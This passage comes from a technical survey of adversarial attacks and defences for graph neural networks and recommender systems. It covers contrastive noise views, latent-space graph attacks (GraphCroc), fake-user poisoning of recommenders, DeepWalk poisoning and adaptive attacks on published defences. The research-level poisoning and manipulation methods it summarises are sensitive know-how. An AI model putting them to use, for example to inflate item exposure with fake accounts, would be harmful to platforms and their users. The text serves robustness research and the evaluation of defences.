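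The sign rule limits how much the noise can vary in direction. In the 64-dimensional embeddings that Yu and colleagues used, two noise vectors for the same node are typically about 41 degrees apart, whereas unrestricted random vectors would be nearly perpendicular. The rule is meant to keep both views close to the original. Removing it lowered recall slightly on all three datasets.

The table shows recall for LightGCN alone and with different kinds of views. The last three rows are variants of SimGCL. (The published table gives two of them the same label, but the text makes clear which one used worst-case noise.)

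| Views | Douban-Book | Yelp2018 | Amazon-Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LightGCN) | 0.1501 | 0.0639 | 0.0410 |
| Deleted edges (SGL) | 0.1732 | 0.0675 | 0.0478 |
| Identical copies | 0.1705 | 0.0671 | 0.0466 |
| Uniform random noise | 0.1772 | 0.0721 | 0.0515 |
| Gaussian random noise | 0.1773 | 0.0718 | 0.0511 |
| Worst-case noise | 0.1561 | 0.0604 | 0.0455 |

With uniform noise, SimGCL beat LightGCN by 18.1%, 12.8% and 25.6%. Its gain over using identical copies was between 4% and 11%. The noise may not account for all of the improvement, because SimGCL also leaves the initial embeddings out of the final average, a change that Yu and colleagues found slightly helpful.

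SimGCL is also faster than SGL, which rebuilds its adjacency matrices in every pass. On Amazon-Book, one pass took 98 seconds with SimGCL, 235 with SGL and 42 with LightGCN, and SimGCL needed about a third fewer passes than SGL. According to *Dual Adversarial Perturbators Generate rich Views for Recommendation* (2024), XSimGCL needs a third of the graph computation that SimGCL does, and no more than LightGCN.

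Worst-case noise, computed with the fast gradient sign method, gave worse results than identical copies on every dataset, and on Yelp2018 it gave worse results than training with no contrastive task. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the noise maximises only the contrastive loss, while the BPR loss has more influence on the recommendations. In APR, by contrast, the noise maximises the ranking loss.

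### Uniformity

Yu and colleagues explain the success of contrastive recommenders by the uniformity of their embeddings, meaning how evenly the vectors spread over all directions. They measure it as

log of the average of exp(−2 · d²)

where d is the distance between two embeddings scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if all embeddings are identical and about −3.9 if they point in random directions in 64 dimensions.

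LightGCN's embeddings form tight clusters. When a user has chosen a popular item, the BPR loss moves the user's vector towards it, so many users gather around the same few items. Averaging over neighbours draws them even closer. InfoNCE counteracts this by pushing nodes apart, and larger noise in SimGCL produced more uniform embeddings. All of SimGCL's gains came from less popular items, and its recall for the most popular 5% fell.

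The version with identical copies supports this explanation, because its contrastive loss only separates nodes. But uniformity helps only up to a point. Training on the contrastive loss alone spread the embeddings almost perfectly evenly, and recall on Yelp2018 dropped to 0.0245, since users were no longer close to the items they liked. With SimGCL, the best noise length was about 0.1 on all three datasets. It is unclear whether noise works better than identical copies because it makes the embeddings even more uniform or because it makes them less sensitive to small changes.

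Researchers continue to vary the noise. *Squeeze and Excitation* (2025) adds it only to the last layer, to keep the earlier layers stable. *Proactive Dimension-Adaptive Denoising for Graph Collaborative Filtering via Representation Coherence* (2026) replaces the noise with dropout, which randomly sets entries of the embeddings to zero, also to make the space more uniform. In *Generative Data Augmentation in Graph Contrastive Learning for Recommendation* (2025), Gaussian noise whose parameters adapt during training worked better than ordinary Gaussian noise. It is therefore possible to improve on random noise without choosing the most damaging direction.

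Other methods still use worst-case noise. *Dual Adversarial Perturbators Generate rich Views for Recommendation* learns perturbations of both the graph and the embeddings that maximise the contrastive loss. *Towards Robust Recommendation via Decision Boundary-aware Graph Contrastive Learning* (2024) combines random and worst-case noise to make the comparisons harder.

### Worst-case views of whole graphs

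Yang, Zhang and Yang (2021), in *Graph Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, had more success with worst-case noise, on a different task. Their method, GASSL, learns one embedding for an entire graph, such as a molecule, without labels. A simple classifier then uses this embedding to predict a property of the graph.

GASSL uses no negative pairs. It feeds the original graph to one network and a perturbed version to another, and the loss is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity of the two outputs. GASSL chooses the noise to maximise this loss. Gradient descent trains one of the networks, and the other network's weights are a moving average of the trained network's past weights. Yang and colleagues tried adding the noise to the node features X and to the first hidden layer H(1), which LAT-GCN also perturbs.

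The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of GASSL and the same pair of networks trained on handcrafted views, such as graphs with deleted nodes or edges. The handcrafted result is the best of four views for each dataset.

| Views | MUTAG | PTC-MR | IMDB-B | IMDB-M | COLLAB | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best handcrafted | 90.5 | 60.5 | 73.9 | 51.6 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| Worst-case noise | 90.9 | 64.6 | 74.2 | 51.7 | 78.0 | 80.2 |

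Worst-case noise performed best on all six datasets, but the gain is more than twice GASSL's standard deviation only on COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks. On PTC-MR, which has 344 molecules, the gain is 4.1 points and the standard deviation is 6.1.

The choice of layer made little difference. On each of four larger sets of molecules, the two layers' best AUC scores differed by at most 0.3 points. Averaged over six batch sizes, noise on the hidden layer scored higher by 0.1 points on two sets, 0.8 on the third and 2.0 on the fourth. The input layer scored higher in 5 of the 24 comparisons, although Yang and colleagues write that the hidden layer was consistently better.

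These results don't contradict SimGCL's, because GASSL has only a self-supervised loss, so its noise cannot target the wrong loss. GASSL also has no comparison with random noise, although much of its own noise is random. Its published algorithm sets every entry to a random value between −0.008 and 0.008, then takes three gradient steps of length 0.008. For a typical MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms and 128 numbers per atom, the random start has a length of about 0.22, while the three steps add at most 0.024. The gradient steps probably still affect the loss more, because random noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient. But testing the random start alone would have been an easy and informative control.

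### Uniform embeddings under attack

The property that helps contrastive recommenders may also help attackers. In *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) added fake users to three datasets to promote ten unpopular items, and compared LightGCN with four contrastive recommenders, including SGL and XSimGCL. The attack increased the promoted items' exposure more in the contrastive models than in LightGCN. Measuring only average accuracy would have missed this because the contrastive models kept their overall accuracy.

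Wang and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the uniform spread of embeddings under contrastive learning. LightGCN leaves unpopular items far from most users, whereas contrastive training moves them closer, so a few fake users are enough to bring a target item into real users' recommendations. They then designed an attack, CLeaR, that spreads the embeddings further. On Douban, a film-rating dataset, CLeaR raised the target items' hit rate in XSimGCL's top 50 to 0.36%, compared with 0.26% for fake users who click on random items.

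The contrastive loss that XSimGCL shares with SGL seems a more likely cause than the noise, since SGL deletes edges and adds no noise. Under CLeaR, XSimGCL exposed the target items more than SGL did on Douban (0.36% against 0.30%) but less on the product-review site Epinions (1.64% against 2.46%) and on Gowalla (0.15% against 0.19%).

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that looks for items with unusual embeddings and pushes them away from their closest users. Against CLeaR, it reduced XSimGCL's hit rate to zero on Douban without lowering accuracy, but only from 1.64% to 1.44% on Epinions, where data are much sparser.

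APR might behave differently under such attacks, because it narrows the range of recommended items instead of widening it. A narrower range could make unpopular items harder to promote, but it would also hide them from users who might like them. The experiment does not test this, because none of the four contrastive models uses worst-case noise.

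## GraphCroc: turning perturbed embeddings back into graphs

Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any graph, but an autoencoder's decoder can still produce a graph from them. In *GraphCroc*, Duan, Ding and colleagues (2024) designed an autoencoder that rebuilds small graphs almost exactly. They then tested it as an attack tool by perturbing a graph's embeddings, decoding them and giving the resulting graph to a classifier that labels whole graphs, such as proteins, instead of single nodes.

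### What one vector per node cannot express

The plain graph autoencoder predicts a link between two nodes when the dot product of their vectors is zero or more, which gives a probability of at least 0.5. It therefore cannot reproduce some simple graphs. In a three-node chain, for example, node 2 is linked to nodes 1 and 3, which are not linked to each other. If nodes 1 and 3 have the same features, a GCN computes the same vector z for both, because their neighbours also match. Their dot product is the squared length of z, which cannot be negative, so the decoder always adds a link between them.

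For the same reason, the decoder links every node to itself. This does little harm in most graphs, where users can ignore these links. The decoder also cannot represent one-way links, because the dot product is the same in both directions.

Short vectors cause another problem. In a graph of three nodes without links, the dot product of every pair must be negative. This is impossible with one number per node, because at least two of any three nonzero numbers have the same sign, so their product is positive. Two numbers per node are enough, since the vectors can then point 120 degrees apart. Duan and colleagues prove that n unlinked nodes need vectors of at least n − 1 numbers.

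Part of the difficulty comes from the cut-off at zero. With a cut-off of 0.4, the numbers 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are enough to represent the chain, because the linked pairs have products of 0.75 and the unlinked pair has a product of 0.25. Duan and colleagues did not test a dot-product decoder with an adjustable cut-off.

### Two vectors per node

GraphCroc gives each node two vectors, p and q, and compares the p of one node with the q of another:

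P̃ = sigmoid(P · Qᵀ)

P and Q hold the two sets of vectors, and P̃ holds the link probabilities. For the chain, one number in each set is enough:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| q | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Nodes 1 and 3 still have identical values, as the encoder requires, but p₁ · q₃ is −1, so they get no link. Nodes 1 and 2 are linked because p₁ · q₂ and p₂ · q₁ are both 1. Each node's product with itself is −1, so the self-links disappear too. In other cases p₁ · q₂ and p₂ · q₁ can differ, which makes one-way links possible.

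DeepWalk with negative sampling also has two vectors per node, and DiGAE, an earlier autoencoder for directed graphs, used this kind of decoder. GraphCroc combines the decoder with a much larger network. Its encoder repeatedly shrinks the graph with pooling layers, and two separate decoder networks expand the result into P and Q.

The larger network contributes most of the improvement. On PROTEINS, a set of 1,113 protein graphs, the plain autoencoder rebuilt links with an AUC of 0.475 and DiGAE with 0.758. GraphCroc's network reached 0.978 with one vector per node and 0.996 with two. However, both decoder networks also receive the adjacency matrices from the encoder's layers, so the scores do not show how much of the graph the latent vectors alone contain.

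### The attack through the latent space

Duan and colleagues attacked a classifier that uses GraphCroc's own encoder. The test has four steps:

1. The encoder turns a graph into a small set of latent vectors Z.
2. The attack adds noise δ to Z.
3. The decoder turns Z + δ into a new adjacency matrix, while the node features stay the same.
4. The encoder and classifier process the new graph.

Pooling leaves fewer latent vectors than nodes. With the published settings, an average-sized protein graph shrinks from 39 nodes to about six, so noise on one vector can affect links throughout the graph.

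GraphCroc compares random noise with two gradient methods, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner method, allowing each at most 400 queries. The Carlini-Wagner method looks for small noise that gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. Both gradient methods measure the size of the noise in the latent space, and neither limits the number of edges that change.

GraphCroc also adjusted the decoder during the attack. The classifier in step 4 uses a fresh encoding of the new graph, which may differ from Z + δ. The adjustment reduces this difference, so more of the noise's effect survives decoding. But the final graph then comes from a decoder altered to help the attack, which may produce less realistic graphs than the original would.

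The table shows accuracy on the clean graphs and after each attack, with the share of changed edges in brackets. IMDB-M contains film collaboration networks, and COLLAB contains scientific collaboration networks.

| Attack | PROTEINS | COLLAB | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graphs) | 82.5% | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| Random noise | 77.1% (5.01%) | 70.0% (5.90%) | 53.5% (4.79%) |
| PGD | 57.4% (5.63%) | 28.8% (35.9%) | 45.7% (24.5%) |
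| Carlini-Wagner | 41.7% (23.7%) | 27.3% (8.29%) | 39.7% (17.4%) |

The PROTEINS results are the clearest evidence that the direction of the noise matters. Random noise and PGD changed about the same share of edges, but accuracy fell by 5.4 points with random noise and 25.1 with PGD. On COLLAB, Carlini-Wagner noise changed slightly more edges than random noise but lowered accuracy by 54 points, compared with 11 for random noise.

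The number of changed links varies widely. The average PROTEINS graph has about 73 links and the average COLLAB graph about 2,460, counting each link once. If the percentages refer to existing links, PGD changed about four links in an average PROTEINS graph, and Carlini-Wagner noise changed about 17. On the same reading, Carlini-Wagner noise changed only 8.29% of the links in COLLAB graphs, but that is about 200 links per graph.

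The experiment doesn't include a run that decodes the vectors without noise. The decoder is imperfect, so some of the changed edges and lost accuracy may come from ordinary reconstruction errors. Duan and colleagues write that their attack is about as effective as attacks that search over edges directly, but they report no figures for such attacks. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks using continuous approximations of the graph end up far from the best solution, and they obtained stronger attacks by searching over edges directly.

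### Small steps and large changes

A small change to the vectors can cause a large change to the graph. In the three-node chain, suppose node 2 has p = −0.05 and q = 0.05 instead of −1 and 1. The links are the same as before, but moving each of these numbers by 0.1, to 0.05 and −0.05, deletes both links in the graph. Moving node 1's numbers by 0.9 instead, from 1 and −1 to 0.1 and −0.1, changes no links.

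GraphCroc's results show a similar mismatch. The Carlini-Wagner method explicitly keeps the latent noise small, yet on PROTEINS it changed four times as many edges as PGD. On COLLAB, PGD changed four times as many as Carlini-Wagner. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to keep the number of changed edges low.

One response is to measure a step by how much it changes the decoder's output instead of by its length. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, define a distance that does this and also takes the classifier into account. They tested it on tabular data. Graphs are harder because the decoder's output changes abruptly when probabilities are rounded to links. In the example, the step that deletes both links lowers their probabilities only from 0.51 to 0.49, while the move of node 1 that changes no link raises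 the probability of a link between nodes 1 and 3 from 0.27 to 0.48. A distance based on these probabilities would therefore be larger for the harmless step.

It is also unclear what "small" should mean for a graph. In *Graph Counterfactual Explainable AI via Latent Space Traversal*, Hansen, Pegios and colleagues (2025) search for alternative graphs in an autoencoder's latent space and call the definition of the nearest alternative an open question.

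### Are the decoded graphs adversarial examples?

A changed prediction is only an error if the correct answer has stayed the same. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, make this explicit for node classification. They call a changed graph adversarial if it meets three conditions:

- The classifier was right about the original graph.
- The true label is the same for the changed graph.
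- The classifier's prediction is different for the changed graph.

GraphCroc's accuracy figures are relevant to the first and third conditions, but Duan and colleagues did not check the second. The PROTEINS labels distinguish enzymes from other proteins. If an attack alters 17 of a protein's 73 links, the new graph might describe a protein with a different function, or one that could not exist. A classifier could then be right to change its prediction. The results therefore show that latent noise can change predictions, but not how many of the new graphs are adversarial in the strict sense.

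Adding even a few edges can change a node's most likely class. Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs with link patterns similar to Cora's, for which they could calculate each node's most likely class. In one setting, where features alone gave 68.4% accuracy, adding one link to a node of the other class changed the most likely class for 9.1% of nodes, and adding three links changed it for 46.8%. These figures apply to single nodes, and the label of a whole graph may be more or less stable.

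The same approach is possible for whole graphs if the label follows a known rule. According to Gosch and colleagues, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) generated label-preserving changes to artificial random graphs in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. The labels of real proteins follow no such rule, so GraphCroc would need either expert judgement or an indirect test.

### How newer generators limit their edits

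Research on counterfactual explanations offers an indirect test. A counterfactual explanation is a realistic input, changed as little as possible, that leads the model to a different prediction, such as a molecule altered so that a model no longer classifies it as toxic. Searching for one resembles an attack, but the aim is to find changes that matter for the label rather than changes that only fool the model.

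Bechtoldt and Bender (2025), in *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation*, generate such graphs with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic graphs in many small steps. They randomise some of a graph's nodes and edges, then the model rebuilds the graph with a new target property. The model works on whole nodes and edges, so its output needs no rounding. The number of noise steps, τ, controls how much of the original graph the model can change.

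But fewer noise steps do not always mean fewer edits. In a test on graphs with eight nodes, the target was the original graph with one edge removed, so one edit could be enough. The average was 2.54 edits with τ = 5, 1.57 with τ = 50 and 3.95 with τ = 200. With τ = 5, 55% of the outputs were valid, meaning connected and drawable without crossing edges, compared with 91% with τ = 50.

Their later method, from *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026), tries increasing values of τ and stops at the first one that changes the prediction. It also records the random choices behind the original graph and reuses them, which should preserve more of its structure. On Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, the edge changes still amounted to 34% of the original edge count. Reusing the random choices did not reduce the edits, which amounted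 to 33% without this step.

To identify adversarial results, Bechtoldt and Bender run every changed graph through a second, separately trained classifier. If only the first classifier's prediction changes, the edit probably depends on a quirk of that model. Their method changed the first classifier's prediction for 97.0% of the Mutagenicity graphs, and both classifiers' predictions for 88.6%. For XPlore, which uses gradients to choose changes to edges and features, the figures were 92.2% and 58.6%, so more than a third of the edits that changed the first classifier's prediction didn't change the second's.

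Running this check on GraphCroc's decoded graphs would be informative, especially if the second classifier used a different encoder. It could not settle the question, because two classifiers can share a weakness and give the same wrong answer.

Other recent generators limit their changes in different ways. *JANUS* (2025) adds malicious nodes to a graph, using latent codes to guide the attack and aligning the result with the original graph's overall structure. *AHSG* uses latent representations and requires the attack to retain the information most relevant to the task, which is closer to requiring that the true label stay the same. *GCFX* (2026) replaces continuous latent vectors with a discrete set of codes before decoding, mainly to make the generated graphs more varied.

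An edge budget is a more direct constraint than any of these. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how people could keep an algorithm from grouping them together. Their method learns a priority for each possible edge change near the person, then selects whole changes within a fixed budget. This guarantees few edits, but Gosch and colleagues show that even a few can change the true label.

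### DefenseVGAE: rebuilding an attacked graph

An autoencoder can also defend against attacks by turning an attacked graph into one that is safer to learn from. In *DefenseVGAE*, Zhang and Ma (2020) train a variational graph autoencoder on the attacked graph, rebuild the links from its embeddings and train a GCN on the result. The autoencoder has only 16 numbers per node, so it cannot easily memorise every link. A planted link between two very different papers may therefore get a low probability and be left out of the rebuilt graph.

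The rebuilt graph is much denser than the original. In the tests against Nettack, Zhang and Ma kept the most probable links, 20 times as many as the graph had before. On Cora, that is about 108,600 links, or 80 per paper instead of four, so at least 95% are new. This density may explain part of the protection, since a planted link that survives is only one of about 80 links to a paper.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of an ordinary GCN and one trained on the rebuilt graph. Polblogs is a network of political blogs. The Nettack rows cover 500 attacked nodes, and the others cover the whole test set.

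| Test | Cora, GCN | Cora, rebuilt | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, rebuilt | Polblogs, GCN | Polblogs, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.4 | 78.6 | 68.1 | 67.8 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| Nettack, 1 edge per target | 54.8 | 81.8 | 28.6 | 66.0 | 89.6 | 94.0 |
| Nettack, 5 edges per target | 3.6 | 19.0 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Metattack, 5% of edges | 67.4 | 67.8 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 77.2 | 93.3 |

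Rebuilding the graph improved accuracy in every attack test, though the gain was negligible for Cora under the strongest Metattack. It lowered accuracy on clean data by less than two points. Simpler defences were sometimes better. On Citeseer, removing links between papers with few words in common gave 79.8% accuracy against one-edge Nettack attacks, compared with 66.0% for DefenseVGAE. Neither attack was designed to account for the rebuilding step, so an adaptive attack might do more damage.

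Newer methods use diffusion models for the same purpose. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) learns from clean graphs and adds a component, absent from DefenseVGAE, that keeps the rebuilt graph close to the attacked one. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) also learns from clean graphs, and reports the best average accuracy under three attacks on graph classifiers. In node classification, its method did less well against attacks that add many plausible edges, because these cause the model to build a graph that differs from the clean one.

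## Tests against attacks that change the graph itself

An attacker can usually add or delete links in a graph but cannot directly change the embeddings inside a model. Training on noisy embeddings therefore helps against attackers only if it also makes the model more robust to changed links. Since 2018, researchers have tested ordinary node embeddings and many defended graph networks by changing links, but they have mostly not tested models trained on noisy embeddings.

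### Poisoning DeepWalk

To poison DeepWalk, an attacker has to predict which embeddings the altered graph will produce. Retraining DeepWalk for every possible change would take far too long, and the random sampling of walks provides no gradient to follow. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, avoid both problems with an earlier result that DeepWalk approximately factorises a matrix. Apart from a constant factor and a logarithm, this matrix is

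(P + P² + … + Pᵂ) · D⁻¹

Here P is the adjacency matrix with each row divided by its node's degree, D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and W is the window size. 64-dimensional embeddings can capture the matrix's 64 largest singular values. The loss depends on the remaining singular values, so the attack changes links to make those values larger.

The singular values depend in turn on the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u that satisfy A · u = λ · D · u. Adding or deleting a link between nodes i and j changes each eigenvalue by approximately

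Δλ = s · ( 2 · uᵢ · uⱼ − λ · (uᵢ² + uⱼ²) )

where s is 1 for an added link and −1 for a deleted one. In the four-paper graph, one solution is λ = −0.5 with u = (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). Linking papers 1 and 4 should raise this eigenvalue by 0.5 · 0.25, or 0.125, to −0.375. The exact new value is −0.333. The formula needs only two entries of each eigenvector, so the attack can score thousands of link changes in seconds.

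The attack estimates DeepWalk's loss from the new eigenvalues and picks the changes with the highest estimates. On a random sample of changes to Cora, these estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss, compared with 0.11 for a version based on gradients. A gradient describes the effect of slightly changing a link's weight, and Bojchevski and Günnemann point out that this is a poor predictor of the effect of adding or removing the whole link.

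DeepWalk was retrained on each poisoned graph. On Polblogs, adding 6% more links lowered classification performance by more than 23%. Attacks on single papers in Cora could change up to three more links than the paper had. They caused 77.9% of the papers to be misclassified on average, compared with 33.6% for random changes, and papers with few links were the easiest targets. In link prediction, where the attack could not change the pairs used for scoring, changing about 12.5% of Cora's links lowered average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks true links above false ones, by almost 10%.

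The attack also harmed other models. Removing 500 links (13.6%) from Citeseer lowered the F1 score by 11.5% for DeepWalk with negative sampling, 10.2% for node2vec and 8.6% for a GCN. Dai and colleagues trained the same kind of DeepWalk with worst-case noise in the same year, but neither paper tests whether this training reduces the damage. Bojchevski and Günnemann set aside Adversarial Network Embedding because it aims to improve embeddings, while they wanted to measure vulnerability.

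Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, attacked link prediction with gradients. They let the entries of the adjacency matrix take values between 0 and 1, ran projected gradient descent through the matrix factorisation, and then added the links whose values ended up closest to 1. To make two nodes look similar, the attack tended to link each node to the other's neighbours. A simple rule based on PageRank, which ranks nodes by importance, did about as well. When the attack was not allowed to change either node's links, it linked the neighbours of one node to the neighbours of the other and still changed the prediction.

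### Nine embedding methods under simple attacks

Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, compared nine embedding methods on six small and medium-sized networks. The methods included DeepWalk, node2vec, several kinds of matrix factorisation and the autoencoder SDNE. They tested 14 attacks, which added, deleted or rewired links at random or by simple rules, such as deleting links between well-connected nodes.

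Classification suffered much more than network reconstruction, in which a classifier tries to recover the original links from embeddings of the poisoned graph. On a Facebook network, most methods kept a reconstruction AUC close to 1 even under heavy random attacks, although node2vec, LINE and SDNE steadily lost accuracy as more links were added. An embedding can therefore preserve most of a graph's links and still become much less useful for classifying nodes, so good link prediction scores may not indicate general robustness.

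Adding links did more harm than deleting them when the attacker could change up to about 20% of the links, but above that limit deleting them did more harm. Classification was also less robust when only 10% of the nodes had labels, which is when Dai and colleagues found worst-case noise most helpful on clean graphs.

Knowing the labels helped the attacker less than researchers often assume. In one university database, links join only different types of node, such as students and courses. An attack that added links between nodes with different labels reinforced this pattern, and node2vec misclassified fewer nodes than before.

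Mara and colleagues used only simple rules and left stronger, optimised attacks for future work, so their results probably understate the damage an attacker could do. None of the nine methods trains on adversarial noise.

### One noise budget for nodes with different numbers of links

A changed link does not move every vector by the same distance. Suppose a node's hidden value is the plain average of its neighbours' values. If it has k neighbours with an average of m and gains one with the value v, its own value changes by

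|v − m| / (k + 1)

A node with two neighbours, both with the value 1, moves from 1 to 0.33 when it gains a neighbour with the value −1, a change of 0.67. A node with ten neighbours of value 1 moves only to 0.82, a change of 0.18. Noise with a budget of 0.2 is large enough to match the effect of the new link at the second node but not at the first. A budget of 0.67 would cover both, but at the second node it would allow as much change as five new neighbours with the value −1, so training would protect that node against a much stronger attack.

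Giving every node the same budget, as LAT-GCN does, therefore protects nodes with few links the least, measured in links. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that these nodes were also the easiest to attack. Dai and colleagues found that sparser graphs worked best with larger budgets, which fits this pattern, but they chose one budget for each graph. Mafi and colleagues derived worst-case feature noise that is actually largest for the best-connected nodes.

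Making the budget proportional to 1 / (k + 1) would correct the sizes in this example. It would be less exact in a GCN, where the weight of a new link also depends on how many links the other node has. It would not correct the direction of the noise, because most directions would still correspond to no possible link.

### Adaptive attacks on graph defences

Many defences look strong because their developers tested them with attacks designed for other models. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes links between nodes with very different features before training a GCN. This stops attacks like Nettack, which often add such links. But an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of the defence, can get past this filter by adding only links that it would keep.

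In 2026, Song and colleagues described the same weakness in defences that use a chosen property to separate harmful links from ordinary ones. An attacker can keep that property unchanged. Song and colleagues mention one alternative, which is to train a detector on links produced by attacks so that it does not depend on a hand-picked property.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven to test, usually the most cited in each category. Besides Jaccard-GCN, the seven included GNNGuard, which removes links between nodes with dissimilar hidden vectors; GRAND, which trains on randomly deleted node features; and SVD-GCN, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation.

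They tested each defence on Cora-ML (a version of Cora) and Citeseer, using evasion and poisoning attacks on single nodes and on the whole test set. They tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on unaltered graphs. For comparison, they ran ordinary attacks on a GCN and passed the altered graphs to the defended models.

A first adaptive attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop, and one on SVD-GCN took three days. SVD-GCN's approximation produces unstable gradients, so Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced it during the attack with a formula that estimates how much of each new link the approximation will preserve. They then tested the altered graphs on the unmodified defence.

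The measure of robustness was the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, only the area above the accuracy of a classifier that ignores links counted, because below that accuracy it would be better to discard the graph. Adaptive attacks reduced these scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attack changed only 2% of the links. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median, kept some of their advantage in some settings.

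Even these results may overstate how robust the defences are, since a better attack might exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A model that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but one that passes on all of them may still fail against an attack designed for it.

They did not test embedding noise. Their survey places both of Jin and Zhang's papers on hidden-layer noise in a "robust training" category, together with feature-noise methods such as GraphAT, and they excluded that category for three reasons. If an attacker has already poisoned the graph, adversarial training makes the model stable around the wrong graph and may reinforce the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would have to account for every attack simulated during training, which takes a great deal of computation. And the reported gains of adversarial training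 on links seemed to come from other techniques.

These reasons apply only partly to LAT-GCN. A trained LAT-GCN is an ordinary two-layer GCN with no noise, so an attacker could run edge PGD directly against it, using its weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed no special techniques to attack an ordinary GCN, so an adaptive evasion test of LAT-GCN should be much easier than their test of SVD-GCN.

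### Adversarial training on changed links

Some of the same researchers confirmed the suspicion about other techniques in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023). They examined the edge PGD training of Xu and colleagues, which trains a GCN on attacked graphs. That method also used self-training, in which a first model predicts topics for the unlabeled papers and a second model learns from those predictions. On Cora, most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training without it could make a model less robust.

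Self-training helped because of how researchers usually test evasion attacks. The model sees the test papers and the clean graph during training, and the attacker then changes the graph. A defence could store the clean graph and use it in place of any altered one. Its predictions would never change under attack, but it would have learned nothing about handling new data.

Gosch and colleagues showed that a trained network can learn a similar shortcut. They trained a flexible model, GPRGNN, on very strong attacks and predicted topics. Its accuracy then hardly changed under any attack, because it had memorised the topic that went with each paper's features.

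They list LAT-GCN among the methods tested in this flawed setting. LAT-GCN avoids the main source of the problem because it does not learn from predicted topics, but its results still do not show how it would handle papers that were absent during training.

Gosch and colleagues left the test papers out of the training graph to remove the shortcut. They also changed the attack and switched the model to GPRGNN, which first computes a vector from each node's own features, then takes a weighted sum of the results after 0 to 10 rounds of averaging over neighbours. Unlike a GCN, whose pattern of averaging is fixed, GPRGNN learns the weights, so it can rely less on the rounds that an attack disrupts most.

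The new attack, LR-BCD, limits the number of changes at each node as well as in the whole graph. With only an overall limit of 5%, an attacker could make 798 changes to Cora-ML. Most papers in that graph have fewer than three links, so the attacker could replace a paper's entire neighbourhood. At each node, LR-BCD changes at most half as many links as the node has, rounded down. Under this rule, the two nodes in the averaging example could gain one and five neighbours, and both would move by 0.67, so one noise budget could suit both. The mismatch is therefore most serious when the attacker can change a fixed number of links at any node, as in many tests with Nettack. LR-BCD's rule also prevents any change at nodes with a single link, which would otherwise be among the easiest targets.

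The table shows results on Citeseer in percent. "Attacked" means that LR-BCD, computed for the model under test, changed up to 25% of the links. The last two columns show the share of papers for which a certificate guarantees a correct prediction despite any five deleted links or any three added ones.

| Model | Clean | Attacked | Certified, 5 deletions | Certified, 3 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
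| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| GCN, trained on LR-BCD | 71.8 | 56.2 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 69.1 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by 10.9 points for the GCN and by 19.3 points for GPRGNN. Training on the right kind of change therefore helps, but the model must also be able to adapt. LAT-GCN may be limited too, because it keeps the GCN's fixed averaging.

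Without the limit on changes per node, GPRGNN also adapted to adversarial training in a less useful way, by ignoring most of the information from neighbours. A model that ignores links is unaffected by changes to them, but then there is little reason to use a graph network. Gosch and colleagues also found that GPRGNN usually did best against the type of attack it was trained on, so the gains might be smaller against other attacks.

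The certificates come from sparse smoothing, which makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each link with a probability of 60% and adding each missing one with a probability of 1%. The model classifies each node in every copy, and the most common prediction wins the vote. If it wins by a large enough margin, changing a few links cannot alter the result. The guarantee applies to this vote rather than to the original model, and it rests on a statistical estimate with a 5% significance level. The GCN scores low partly because it handles such incomplete graphs badly. Its vote was correct for only 38.3% of the papers before any attack.

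### The 2026 benchmark

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark that compares seven attacks and eight defences on six graphs, under both evasion and poisoning. It includes more than 453,000 training runs. Each attack changes one to five links or features to make a model misclassify a chosen node.

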